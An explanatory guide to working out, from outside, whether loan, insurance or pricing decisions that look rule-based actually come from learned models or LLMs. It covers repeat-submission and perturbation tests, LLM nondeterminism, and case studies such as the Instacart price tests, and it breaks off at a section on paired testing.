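# Detecting Undisclosed Learned Models Behind Decisions That Look Rule-Based

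## What separates a fixed rule from a learned model?

Lenders, insurers and public agencies use software to help decide who gets a loan, what a policy costs and who qualifies for a benefit. In some of these systems people wrote the decision criteria, while in others an algorithm derived them from data, usually records of earlier cases. Applicants can seldom tell which kind they are dealing with, because either way they fill in a form and receive an answer. Some organisations also say their systems apply fixed criteria when a statistical model or a language model largely determines the decisions. Researchers, journalists, claimants and campaign groups have therefore developed ways to work out from the outside what produced a decision.

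In a rule-based system, people write the decision criteria, such as "refuse if income is below 30,000". In a learned model, an algorithm fits the criteria to data. Learned models range from a formula short enough to write on a sheet of paper to a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, and the small ones are easy to mistake for rules.

### One loan, decided five ways

A hypothetical applicant asks for a loan of 8,000. She earns 31,000 a year, has held her job for three years, owes 6,000 elsewhere and missed one card payment in the past twelve months.

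A lender might use a written rule that refuses anyone who earns less than 30,000 or who missed more than one payment in the past year. An applicant who passes both tests gets the loan. Somebody at the lender chose 30,000 and could, in principle, tell her why.

Or the lender's credit committee might agree on a scorecard, a table of points for each characteristic. She gets 30 points for her income band, 20 for three years in a job, 20 for modest debts and 5 for a single missed payment, where a clean record would have earned 25. Her total is 75 and the pass mark is 70, so she gets the loan. According to Open Risk Manual's *Expert Scorecards*, experts set many scorecards without any statistical process, and it is best to use separate names for expert and statistical scorecards.

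A fitted scorecard can look the same on paper, but its points come from a calculation. MathWorks' *About Credit Scorecards*, a software maker's manual, describes the usual steps. An analyst sorts each characteristic into bands, measures how well each band separates good borrowers from bad ones, and then fits a logistic regression, a formula that estimates the odds of repayment by adding up a weighted contribution from each characteristic. The measure for each band, called its "weight of evidence," is the natural logarithm of the share of all good borrowers who fall in the band divided by the share of all bad borrowers who do.

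Suppose 10% of this lender's good borrowers had one missed payment, against 25% of the bad ones. The weight of evidence for one missed payment is ln(0.10/0.25), or −0.92. For a clean record, with 85% of the good borrowers and 60% of the bad, it is ln(0.85/0.60), or +0.35, a difference of 1.27. Suppose also that the regression gives this characteristic a weight of 0.8, and the lender scales the card so that every 20 points double the odds of repayment. One unit of log-odds is then worth 20/ln 2, or about 29 points, and a single missed payment lowers the score by 0.8 × 29 × 1.27, also about 29 points, compared with a clean record. The committee had set this deduction at 20 points. With every other entry unchanged, her total drops from 75 to 66, and the lender refuses her. *Logistic Regression and the Scorecard*, a chapter of an online textbook, proves that any logistic regression on inputs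 prepared like this is equivalent to an additive points table.

A large tree-based model uses decision trees instead of points. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions (income above 28,500? job held for more than 14 months?) that ends in a number. The US Food and Drug Administration's glossary for makers of medical software defines boosting as training models one after another so that each new one focuses on the errors of the one before. The program adds up the numbers from several hundred small trees and converts the sum into a probability. If her sum is −2.6, her estimated risk of default is 1/(1 + e^2.6), about 7%, and a lender with a cut-off of 8% approves her. Since one question can depend on the answer to another, a missed payment may count heavily against somebody new in a job and hardly at all against somebody with three years' service. A plain points table cannot express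 that. Models of this type are common. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that gradient boosting accounted for 32% of all reported AI use cases, far more than any other type.

Finally, the lender might give the application to a large language model (LLM), a learned model that reads and writes text and takes instructions in ordinary language. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) includes the full instruction from one experiment, in which researchers told the model to act as a loan expert, gave it a summary of the loan, and required a short friendly note to the applicant plus one field reading Approved or Denied. In *Accept or Deny?* (2025), researchers converted table rows into text and tested ten LLMs on loan approval. These experiments show that such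 a system is easy to build, but not how many lenders use one. In this case, the field might read Denied, and the note might include a kind sentence about the missed card payment.

| Implementation | Origin of the criteria | Same input, same answer? | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | People | Yes | Two conditions | Approved |
| Hand-set scorecard | People | Yes | A short table | Approved (75 points) |
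| Fitted scorecard | Algorithm, from past loans | Yes, until someone refits it | A short table | Refused (66 points) |
| Boosted trees | Algorithm, from past loans | Yes, until someone retrains it | Hundreds of trees | Approved (7% risk) |
| LLM | Algorithm, from text, plus a written instruction | Not necessarily | Billions of numbers | Refused, this time |

### Learned, variable and complex are different things

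People often treat "learned", "unpredictable" and "complicated" as one property. The table shows them coming apart.

Whether a system is a fixed rule or a learned model depends on how its criteria were produced. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, distinguishes three kinds of automation. An organisation can code the rules that a policy process has already produced. It can train a model to imitate the past judgments of its staff, as some schools do with essay grading. Or it can train a model to predict an outcome, such as repayment, and base decisions on the prediction. Only the first gives a rule-based system. The textbook adds that people can apply learned criteria by hand. A clerk who adds up a fitted scorecard on paper is still applying a learned model.

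LLMs make this distinction slightly less clear, because an operator can put a human-written criterion, such as "refuse if income is below 30,000", into the model's instructions. But whether the system follows that criterion depends on how a learned model processes the text, so the system as a whole still counts as learned.

Both a written rule and a learned model can give the same output every time for the same input. A frozen model is a learned model that nobody is updating any more, so its numbers are fixed and it behaves as a fixed function, just as a written rule does. The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* calls an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time for the same input, and lists static look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers together as examples. A textbook passage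 from RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, notes that locked AI can still vary if it contains non-deterministic steps or if the user can move the cut-off.

LLMs are the main case of a non-deterministic step. A frozen LLM computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software around it commonly picks one at random according to those probabilities. Operators can switch off the random draw, but some variation may remain. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a busy server processes many requests together and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic, so the result for one request can depend on which others arrived with it. Engineers can remove this variation too, though this slows the system somewhat. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes exactly repeatable output from large models as a tractable engineering problem.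 A written rule can also give varying answers, for instance because it uses today's date or a credit file that changed overnight.

A lender can even replace a frozen model with a lookup table. Suppose the boosted trees take only five income bands, four bands for time in job, three for missed payments and four for debt. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 240 possible combinations. The lender can run all 240 through the model once, save the answers in a table and delete the model. An ordinary program then looks up each applicant's row and gives identical results, with no machine learning in the code. With dozens of inputs the full table becomes too large to store, so this works only for small models or parts of large ones. Whether such a table counts as "a model" matters, as the US insurer Allstate's rating table will show.

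Complexity is a matter of degree, and it also doesn't show whether a rule was written or learned. The fitted scorecard is simple even though it was learned, and a written benefits code can have hundreds of pages of exceptions that hardly anyone can remember. In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), Katherine Strandburg, a law professor at New York University, observes that even a simple function can be hard to grasp if it has many inputs. She also calls automated assessment "utterly rule-like", meaning that the software takes specified facts into account in a specified way and leaves no room for discretion. In that sense a neural network is as much a rule as an income threshold, and an operator who uses either one may be telling the truth when they say "we apply the same criteria to everyone".

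### Why a learned model can pass for a rule

Applicants judge a system by its interface, which is mostly independent of how the system makes decisions. American Banker's *Teachers Federal Credit Union joins AI-based lending trend* describes a typical arrangement at a US lender. Customers fill in standard loan and credit card applications on the website, machine-learning models make the decisions, and human credit experts validate them. Customers encounter a form and a person with authority to sign, although the credit union handled 80% to 90% of its loans with automated underwriting.

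Published eligibility lists have the same effect. A list such as "You must be 18, resident here and earning 30,000" can be accurate and still leave out most of the process if a model scores everyone who meets its criteria.

Reason codes, the short standard phrases that explain a refusal, are also easy to produce for any of the five systems. With a scorecard, the lender can name the characteristic on which the applicant fell furthest short of the maximum. For tree models, analysts use methods that estimate how much each input contributed to the output. Among the firms using AI in the Bank of England survey, 72% used feature importance, which ranks inputs by their overall influence, and 64% used Shapley values, which can show how much each input contributed to a single prediction. An LLM writes a sentence. The invented applicant could receive "recent missed payment" from either the fitted scorecard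 or the LLM, so she couldn't tell from the phrase which one her lender uses.

### Mixed systems

Most real systems are less pure than the five versions above. Strandburg thinks complete automation of consequential decisions is uncommon and will stay so, for legal and moral reasons. The Bank of England survey is consistent with this: 55% of AI use cases involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey dates from 2024 and covered every kind of use, from fraud detection to IT, so it is a loose guide to lending today. *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that AI tools now score business borrowers and draft loan memos before the bankers meet, often at banks that have not updated their rules.

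In a mixed system, a model flags, ranks or recommends, and a rule or an official formally decides. Strandburg compares several forms of this arrangement to existing law. Many US states require a finding of intoxication above a set blood alcohol level and leave lower readings to judgment; a lender can likewise refuse every score below 500 and send the middle range to staff. Some speed limits create a presumption of unsafe driving, with narrow exceptions, and a model's recommendation can work the same way. Federal judges must calculate and consider the sentencing guidelines but may depart from them. Strandburg worries that, under this advisory arrangement, officials cannot sensibly decide when to depart from a recommendation without knowing its basis. An official's signature adds little if the official doesn't know why the model made the recommendation.

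A fixed rule can depend on a learned model, as in "refuse if the risk score is below 620". A person wrote this rule and its threshold is fixed, but a learned model produces the score. An operator who discloses only the threshold is describing a real rule while concealing most of how the decision is made.

### What the difference means for the person affected

A written rule has a text that an applicant can find, read and check against her case, and she can argue that the rule is bad. A learned model has inputs, weights and a target, but for many models nobody can state the logic in a form a person could dispute. Even the operator may not know it. In the Bank of England survey, 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, largely because they had bought it from someone else.

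Errors in an applicant's file are harder to correct when a learned model makes the decision. If her file wrongly shows two missed payments, she can see from a written rule that this entry caused her rejection. If the model combines several hundred decision trees, she cannot tell which of fifty entries to check first.

Learned models also depend on proxies, measurable things that stand in for what the operator cares about. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss an American health system that used an algorithm to pick patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict healthcare costs. Black patients tended to cost less than equally ill patients of other races, so the algorithm underestimated how much they would benefit, without anyone having to write a criterion about race.

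A learned model can also change silently. The FDA points out that the same inputs can produce a different output before and after an update. PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can't See* (2026) reports that the lender Affirm introduced a new model at US checkouts that approves people its earlier models would have declined. Affirm announced the change, and these customers benefited. A lender can just as easily retrain its model without telling anyone and start declining people it would have approved, while the form and the eligibility list stay the same. Some updating is even legally expected in credit, because under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.2 Definitions* (2022), a US scoring system counts as "empirically derived" only if the lender periodically revalidates it and adjusts it as necessary.

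Written rules can cause harm too. Barocas and his co-authors point to the British Post Office, where courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over some twenty years based on flawed accounting software. In an American system that assessed ill people for a state-provided caregiver, an assessor recorded that one person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. Programmers can also mistranslate a policy or resolve its ambiguities without the authority to do so. Learned models have one advantage, since somebody must name an explicit target, while the purpose of a negotiated rule can be impossible to recover. Knowing whether a decision came from a learned model or a plain rule is therefore not enough to tell whether it was harmful.

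### The evidence open to outsiders

Someone outside the organisation can use test cases, records of past decisions and documents. Testing requires black-box access, which means being able to submit cases and see the results without seeing the code. A tester could submit the invented application twice, then again with the missed payment removed, and compare the answers. Where testing is impossible or unlawful, an analyst can use records of several thousand past applications and their outcomes to check whether the published criteria account for the results. Useful documents include regulatory filings, contracts with software suppliers, refusal letters, and replies to subject access requests, which people make to get a copy of the data an organisation holds about them.

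In *Black-Box Testing and Auditing of Bias in ADM Systems* (2024), Krafft and colleagues classify the tests available to people who can observe only the inputs and outputs of an algorithmic decision-making (ADM) system. They find that circumstances often dictate the choice of test. Some tests need an independent source of correct answers, which an outsider may lack, and business secrecy also constrains the investigation.

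Test cases and past records show how a system behaves, but behaviour is an imperfect guide to how it was made. If the committee had happened to set the penalty for a missed payment at 29 points, its scorecard and the fitted one would agree on every applicant, and no number of test cases could distinguish them, though the minutes of the committee's meeting could.

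## What does submitting the same case twice reveal?

The easiest way to test an unknown system is to submit the same case several times and compare the results. This test, a consistency probe, requires no theory about which inputs matter. If the lender refuses the invented applicant at ten o'clock and approves her five minutes later, with every answer on the form unchanged, then something other than those answers affects the decision.

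Most of the work is keeping the case the same. The tester first writes down every input, including those the form fills in automatically, such as the date, the browser and the phone's location. She submits the case several times within a few minutes, from one account and one device, and saves a time-stamped screenshot of each result. Then she repeats the round on other days, from a second account and from another device, changing one of these at a time so that she can tell which one mattered if the answer changes.

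A formal loan application can leave a mark on the applicant's credit file, so a second application is not quite the same case as the first. Quote tools and eligibility checkers that record nothing are better suited to repeat testing. A system may also recognise a duplicate and return the stored answer, in which case twenty submissions give no more evidence than one. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) restricted the repetition trials in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* to open models because commercial services may store and reuse answers without disclosing it.

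### How many repeats are enough

Suppose each run approves the case with probability p, independently of the other runs. All n runs approve with probability p^n, and all n refuse with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing both outcomes at least once is therefore

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

If a system approves a case 95% of the time, a tester who submits it 20 times has about a 64% chance of seeing a disagreement, since 0.95^20 is about 0.36 and 0.05^20 is negligible. More than a third of the time, she would see 20 approvals and might conclude that the system was consistent. Submitting the case only twice would produce a disagreement less than 10% of the time.

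| Chance of approval per run | 2 runs | 20 runs | 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 80% | 32% | 99% | over 99% |
| 95% | 10% | 64% | 95% |
| 99% | 2% | 18% | 45% |

*Chance that a tester sees both outcomes at least once*

The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on how often the system gives its rarer answer when all the runs agree. If that answer has probability q, the chance that n runs all give the more common one is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Twenty identical answers therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only values of q above about 15%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 identical answers. The limit applies only to that case under the conditions of the test. Twenty runs in the same minute probably used the same version of the model on the same servers,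 so they are weak evidence of how the system will behave next week.

### Why an LLM's answers vary

An LLM service generates text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At higher temperatures, it picks less likely tokens more often. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same prompt should give the same text every time.

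In practice, a language model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" was sent 1,000 times to a large open model at that setting. The model produced 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

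The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. An LLM performs an enormous number of these additions for every token.

The order of the additions depends on the size of the batch, the set of requests that a server processes together. In a large batch, each processor core can do a whole sum alone. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum across several cores and add the parts at the end, which changes the rounding. Thinking Machines found that the calculations repeat exactly if the whole batch is the same, although many engineers had blamed the variation on parallel processors finishing in an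 unpredictable order. The variation looks random to outsiders because they can't see or control the batch.

The researchers then switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 completions matched. In a separate speed trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with these routines, even after some tuning, compared with 26 seconds without them.

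All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Rounding has hundreds of chances to change a letter of several paragraphs, but few to change a lender's one-word decision field. A tester should therefore compare the full wording of the letters as well as the decisions. The wording may also help to identify the model, but varied wording alone is weak evidence that a learned model is in use, since an ordinary program can rotate stock sentences.

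Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities varied between runs. They took four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, ran each configuration 50 times on four types of processor, and varied which other questions shared the batch. Most probabilities barely changed. The variation was concentrated in tokens with a probability between about 0.1 and 0.9, and negligible for tokens close to 0 or 1.

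They explain that rounding disturbs the model's raw scores by similar amounts everywhere, but softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. If the only options are Approved and Denied, the probability of Approved is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the gap between the two scores. If rounding raises d by 0.1, a probability of 50% becomes 52.5%, while 99% becomes 99.1%.

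So borderline cases are the best ones to resubmit. At temperature zero, the decision can change between runs only when the two outcomes are nearly tied. With random sampling, a case that the system approves half the time needs six runs for a 95% chance of showing both outcomes, while a case it approves 99% of the time needs 299. A written rule treats an income of 29,999, just below the threshold, as consistently as an income of 5,000. Fu and colleagues tested fairly small models on exam questions, so applying their result to loan applicants is an inference, but the softmax step is the same in both cases.

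### What agreement and disagreement are worth

A long run of identical answers is weak evidence for a fixed rule, because many other systems would also produce it. Pinhanez and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to LLMs ten times each and counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine answers matched. At a low temperature of 0.3, small models were typically consistent on 50% to 80% of the questions. Three models with 50 to 80 billion parameters were consistent on 96% to 99%, and on 87% to 98% even at a temperature of 1.0. A tester who repeated a few ordinary cases on one of these three would probably see no variation. Consistency also doesn't imply accuracy, since one of the three gave a consistent wrong answer to 29% of the questions.

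A written rule always gives 20 identical answers, while an LLM that approves the case 95% of the time gives 20 approvals with probability 0.36, by the formula above. Twenty approvals therefore favour the rule over that LLM by a modest factor of about 2.8. A fitted scorecard or a frozen tree model also gives the same answer every time, so the factor against either is exactly 1, however many times she repeats the case.

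Disagreement is much stronger evidence, though for a narrower claim. A fixed rule that uses only the visible inputs can't give two answers to the same case, so one genuine disagreement shows that the system isn't such a rule. It doesn't show that the system contains a learned model, because the rule may use an input the applicant can't see, or somebody may have changed the rule between the two runs.

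### Matching the pattern to a cause

The arrangement of the differences usually says more than their existence.

| Pattern across repeats | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Answers flip between back-to-back runs on one account, in no order and at a similar rate every day | Random sampling |
| Flips are rare and confined to borderline cases; long texts begin alike and then diverge | Numerical effects in LLM serving |
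| Each account keeps its own answer, but accounts differ, with a few distinct levels | Price experiment |
| The answer follows the time, location or device, and the old answer returns with the old setting | Hidden input |
| Answers hold steady until some date, then shift in scattered directions across many cases | Retraining |
| Answers hold steady until some date, then change for every case on one side of a line | Changed rule |
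| Answers take hours or days, arrive in office hours, and differ with the person who signs | Different human reviewers |

These are tendencies, and some pairs are hard to tell apart. If the tester follows a single case, retraining and a changed rule both look like a sudden step. She can distinguish them better by resubmitting a fixed set of perhaps thirty varied cases every week. If everyone who earns less than 32,000 starts to fail on the same day, somebody probably moved a threshold. If the results for six of the thirty change and no simple rule separates them from the rest, retraining is more likely. This is easier with a system that reports a score or a price, because it shows small shifts that a yes or no would hide.

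### The Instacart test

One person with one account can't easily detect a price experiment, because her price may never change. Having many people submit the same case at once addresses this problem. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports such a test on Instacart, a US grocery delivery platform. Groundwork, an economic think tank, ran the test with Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union.

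In September 2025 volunteers joined five sessions, each covering one Safeway or Target store. Organisers guided them as they added the same 18 to 20 items to their baskets, and the volunteers sent in screenshots of the prices without buying anything. They chose in-store pick-up for the Safeway stores to keep delivery costs out of the comparison. Four sessions took place by video call. Participants in the fifth sat in one conference room about a mile from the store, so location could not explain any differences. The results looked the same as in the other sessions. Of 437 participants, 193 sent in complete and correct data.

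About 74% of the items had more than one price. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington, D.C., cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Among the items that varied, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Whole baskets differed by about 7%. Groundwork converts this into $1,200 a year for a household of four, but that assumes the family always gets the high prices. If Instacart reassigned people at random from one test to the next, much of the difference would even out.

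Nearly all the shoppers at a Target in Saint Paul also fell into one of seven groups, and everyone within a group saw the same price for every item. Independent random draws would hardly ever produce this, so something was assigning people to groups. If 14 items each had two equally likely prices, there would be 2^14, or 16,384, possible combinations of prices, yet about a quarter of the shoppers shared the cheapest one.

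The researchers checked whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart predicted the prices, and found only small, statistically insignificant differences. The sample was neither large nor representative, and they had no shopping histories for the Safeway sessions, so they could have missed a weak link. But the result fits Instacart's reply that it assigned customers to price tests at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. The company said most customers saw the standard price and that only 10 retail partners ran such tests. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge, and had been testing how large that charge should be.

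The test showed that item, store and time did not determine the price, but not that a learned model was involved, since a few lines of ordinary code can assign shoppers to groups at random. The evidence for AI came from Instacart's marketing. Instacart had bought Eversight, a maker of AI pricing software, in 2022, and told retailers on its website that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment".

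Groundwork and its partners published their findings on December 9, 2025. On December 22, Instacart ended all item price tests on its platform and repeated that the tests had never used personal data. Tests of promotions and discounts continue, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, which also describes a reported investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and a letter from New York's attorney general demanding details. After the findings, Maryland's governor championed a law that took effect on October 1, 2026. Consumer Reports' *Maryland Passes First Law in U.S. Banning Personalized Pricing in Grocery Stores* says the law bars grocers from using a customer's personal data to raise her price, with exemptions for customers who consent and for prices aimed at groups. A purely random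 price test, which Instacart says it ran, would seem to fall outside the ban.

In October 2026 the FTC ordered Instacart and eight other companies to hand over information on the "inputs, tools and procedures" used to set individual prices and pay (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). The orders are part of a market study and do not imply a finding of wrongdoing.

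### When the same case may not be the same

This method suits groceries better than taxi fares, because fares normally change from one second to the next and grocery prices do not. For Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, 174 volunteers priced rides on Uber and Lyft in March and April 2026, generally within six minutes of one another. Across 30 routes checked remotely, the median gap between the lowest and highest price groups was 42.4%.

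Both companies replied that these were different cases. Uber said its prices change almost every second, that imprecise GPS can make two phones side by side seem up to 32 feet apart, and that the app's loading time can alter the information behind a price. Lyft suggested an "observer effect", in which dozens of people checking one route pushed up the apparent demand for it. Consumer Reports acknowledges it could not control for driver supply, traffic or exact location. But 37 volunteers who checked one Lyft route in Atlanta within the same minute mostly saw one of two starting fares, about $12.93 or $14.99. A continuously moving market would not obviously produce two clusters. Discounts then spread the final prices from $2.28 to $14.99, and both companies say they use personal data for discounts.

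Christo Wilson, a computer scientist who had earlier audited both companies' pricing for San Francisco, doubted that a few dozen people could have such a large effect. A tester could check this by pricing the same route with five volunteers one evening and fifty the next. If Lyft is right, the smaller group should see lower fares.

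## What do small changes to a case reveal?

Once a tester knows how much the answers vary for an unchanged case, she can run a perturbation probe, in which she alters one or a few details and observes how the result changes. A sensible order is to sweep one input through its range, locate any cut-off exactly, and repeat the search with different values for the other inputs. She can then alter details that shouldn't matter, and finally submit lawful but rare or odd combinations.

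### Sweeping one input

To sweep income, the tester submits the same case with incomes of 15,000, 16,000 and so on up to 60,000. If the system returns a score or a price, she can plot it against income, and the shape of the plot is a clue to the kind of system.

| System | Typical sweep of one input | When other inputs change |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Flat, with one or two jumps at round numbers | The jumps stay where they are |
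| Scorecard | A few steps, one per band | Each step keeps its size in points |
| Boosted trees | Many small steps at uneven numbers | Steps grow, shrink or reverse |
| Regression on raw numbers | A smooth slope | The slope stays the same on the model's own scale |

A decision tree gives the same output for every case in a region, so its output jumps at the edges of regions, while a logistic regression's output changes continuously. But a model whose output moves in steps isn't always a tree. Tramèr and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested an Amazon service that by default sorted each numeric input into bins with equal numbers of training cases before fitting a regression. Its output also moved in steps, and they had to search for the edges of the bins.

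A lender whose cut-offs fall at 27,340 and 33,815 probably derived them from data on past customers, because a committee would have picked rounder numbers. Round cut-offs are weaker evidence that a committee chose them, since an analyst may have rounded the cut-offs of a fitted scorecard.

### Locating a cut-off

Suppose a lender's rule refuses incomes below 30,000, and the lender answers only Approved or Refused. The tester has seen a refusal at 20,000 and an approval at 40,000. She tries the midpoint, 30,000, and gets an approval, so the cut-off is no higher than that. She then tries 25,000 and 27,500, and the lender refuses both. Each query halves the remaining range, a method called bisection, so after n queries the range is 20,000/2^n. After eleven queries it is just under 10, with a refusal at about 29,990 and an approval at 30,000. Checking every multiple of 10 could have taken nearly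 2,000 queries.

Bisection assumes that the answer changes only once within the range. If the lender also refused incomes between 34,000 and 35,000, the search above would have missed those refusals, so it helps to do a coarse sweep first. Bisection also assumes consistent answers. One random refusal sends the search into the wrong half, and no later query corrects this, so she should repeat the last few queries.

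### When the cut-off moves

Next she changes another input and searches again. The original case is the applicant from the first section, with three years in her job, debts of 6,000 and one missed payment. The table gives the lowest income at which each of three invented systems would approve the application.

| Case | Written rule | Hand-set scorecard | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30,000 | 30,000 | 29,640 |
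| Debts of 12,000 | 30,000 | 34,000 | 32,180 |
| Different postcode | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,450 |
| One year in job | 30,000 | 34,000 | 31,370 |
| One year in job, debts of 12,000 | 30,000 | 38,000 | 33,020 |
| One year in job, different postcode | 30,000 | 34,000 | 35,890 |

The income cut-off never moves under the written rule and moves every time under the learned model, but it also moves under the scorecard, which a committee wrote. Suppose the scorecard gives 20 points for incomes from 26,000, 30 from 30,000, 35 from 34,000 and 45 from 38,000. The applicant needs 70 points to pass and has 45 from everything except income, so she needs 25 more and must earn at least 30,000. If debts of 12,000 lower her score by 10 points, she needs 35 from income, and the cut-off rises to 34,000.

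Some short written rules also have moving cut-offs. The rule "Refuse if debts exceed 20% of income" puts the income cut-off at 30,000 for someone who owes 6,000 and at 60,000 for someone who owes 12,000. A moving cut-off therefore rules out a fixed income threshold, but not every rule a person might write.

If the tester only wants to know whether the cut-off moves, she needs two queries each time instead of eleven. She can change the debt and resubmit the case at 29,990 and at 30,000. If the case is approved at the lower figure or refused at the higher one, the cut-off has moved.

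### Testing for additivity

A points table is additive, meaning each characteristic contributes a fixed amount whatever the others are. If the lender reveals scores, four queries give a basic test of this. At an income of 31,000, the hand-set card gives 75 points in the original case, 65 with the higher debt, 65 with one year in the job and 55 with both. The extra debt lowers the score by 10 points whether the employee is long-serving or new. If it lowered the score by 10 points for one and 25 for the other, the system could not be a plain points table.

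*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) applies this idea by varying one input for many cases and plotting a curve for each. If the model is additive, the curves are parallel. If they cross or spread apart, the effect of that input depends on other inputs. Averaging the curves can hide these differences. In one simulation, raising an input increased the prediction for about half the cases and reduced it for the rest, so the average was almost flat.

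A test for additivity has to use the scale on which the model's factors would add up. A logistic regression is additive in log-odds, but it looks non-additive to a tester who compares probabilities, because the same step in log-odds moves a probability near 50% more than one near 0% or 100%. Insurers often set prices by multiplying factors, and in that case the tester should compare percentage changes in price.

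With yes-or-no answers, she can look for a reversal. In the last column of the table, doubling the debt raises the cut-off more than changing the postcode does when the applicant has three years in her job (32,180 against 30,450). When she has one year in the job, changing the postcode raises it more (35,890 against 33,020). No points table can produce this reversal, because a change that takes away more points than another does so in every case.

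A fitted scorecard passes the additivity test just as a hand-set one does. Failing the test suggests a learned model, but people also write rules with exceptions, such as a higher income threshold for new employees in certain postcodes. Hand-written rules are a less likely explanation when there are many such exceptions at uneven values, though queries alone can't rule them out.

### Does more income ever hurt?

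A monotonicity test checks whether a change that should help an applicant ever harms her. The tester submits pairs of cases that differ only in income and looks for any pair in which the applicant with the higher income does worse. For means-tested benefits, the tester looks for the reverse, since a higher income normally reduces the award.

Learned models can fail this test even when nothing in their training data suggests they should. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) gives an example with five past loans, in which people with longer contracts never received smaller loans. A small decision tree reproduces all five decisions. But for an applicant who earns 30,000 and has no children, it predicts a high loan if the contract length is 9 and only a medium one if the length is 10.

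Random pairs may miss a failure like this. Sharma and Wehrheim's method fits a decision tree to answers already collected from the system, then uses a logic solver to find pairs of cases where the tree breaks monotonicity. It submits those pairs to the real system. If the system passes, the method adds its answers to the data and fits the tree again. In trials on 90 models, this could find failures more effectively and efficiently than random testing.

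A lender that approves 31,000, refuses 31,500 and approves 32,000 is probably not applying criteria that a person chose. The absence of such reversals is much weaker evidence that a person did choose them, because credit modellers often force their models to be monotonic, meaning that raising an input can move the score in only one direction. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) argues that every credit model should meet this requirement for the relevant inputs, since otherwise the reasons given for refusals will not make sense. The constraint also reduces performance only slightly. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) compared boosted trees with and without it on five public credit datasets. On large datasets, a standard measure of how well a model ranks risky borrowers above safe ones typically fell by less than 0.2%, and the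 largest drop in any comparison was about 2.9%.

Monotonicity does not guarantee fairness. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) points out that the constraint controls the direction of each input's effect but not how error rates differ between groups.

### Irrelevant details and odd cases

If a lender says it considers income, debts and time in job, then the applicant's email provider, browser and postcode should make no difference. A tester can check this by changing them one at a time. If the lender only answers yes or no, she should start with an applicant right at the cut-off, because a small effect won't change the decision anywhere else. If one of these changes affects the result, the published criteria are incomplete. The missing criterion could still be a written rule, such as a list of excluded postcodes.

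A tester needs to compare each change with repeats of the unchanged case. If random variation flips a borderline decision one time in ten, and she tries twenty irrelevant details once each, she should expect about two of them to appear to change the decision by chance alone.

Rare combinations test what a system does where it had few or no examples to learn from. A 68-year-old in her first month at a job that pays 190,000 might ask to borrow 400. A written rule applies to her as it does to anyone else. A learned model has to extrapolate from people unlike her and may give a strange result, such as a much worse score than she would get with an income of 180,000. But extrapolation can also look sensible. Goldstein and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 1,000 simulated cases, none of which had positive values for both inputs. Where both were positive,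 its predictions continued the curve from elsewhere. They note that other algorithms would probably extrapolate differently. A tester can therefore learn something from a strange answer but very little from an ordinary one.

### Paired testing and Italian car insurance

Paired testing applies the same idea to people. The tester compares the results of two applicants who differ in a single trait, such as sex or place of birth, and repeats this over many pairs. The sign test is a simple way to check whether the differences favour one side more often than a fair coin would. If 20 pairs differ and 16 of them go against women, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 1.2% of the time. A US campaign group used paired applicants to test the lender Upstart.

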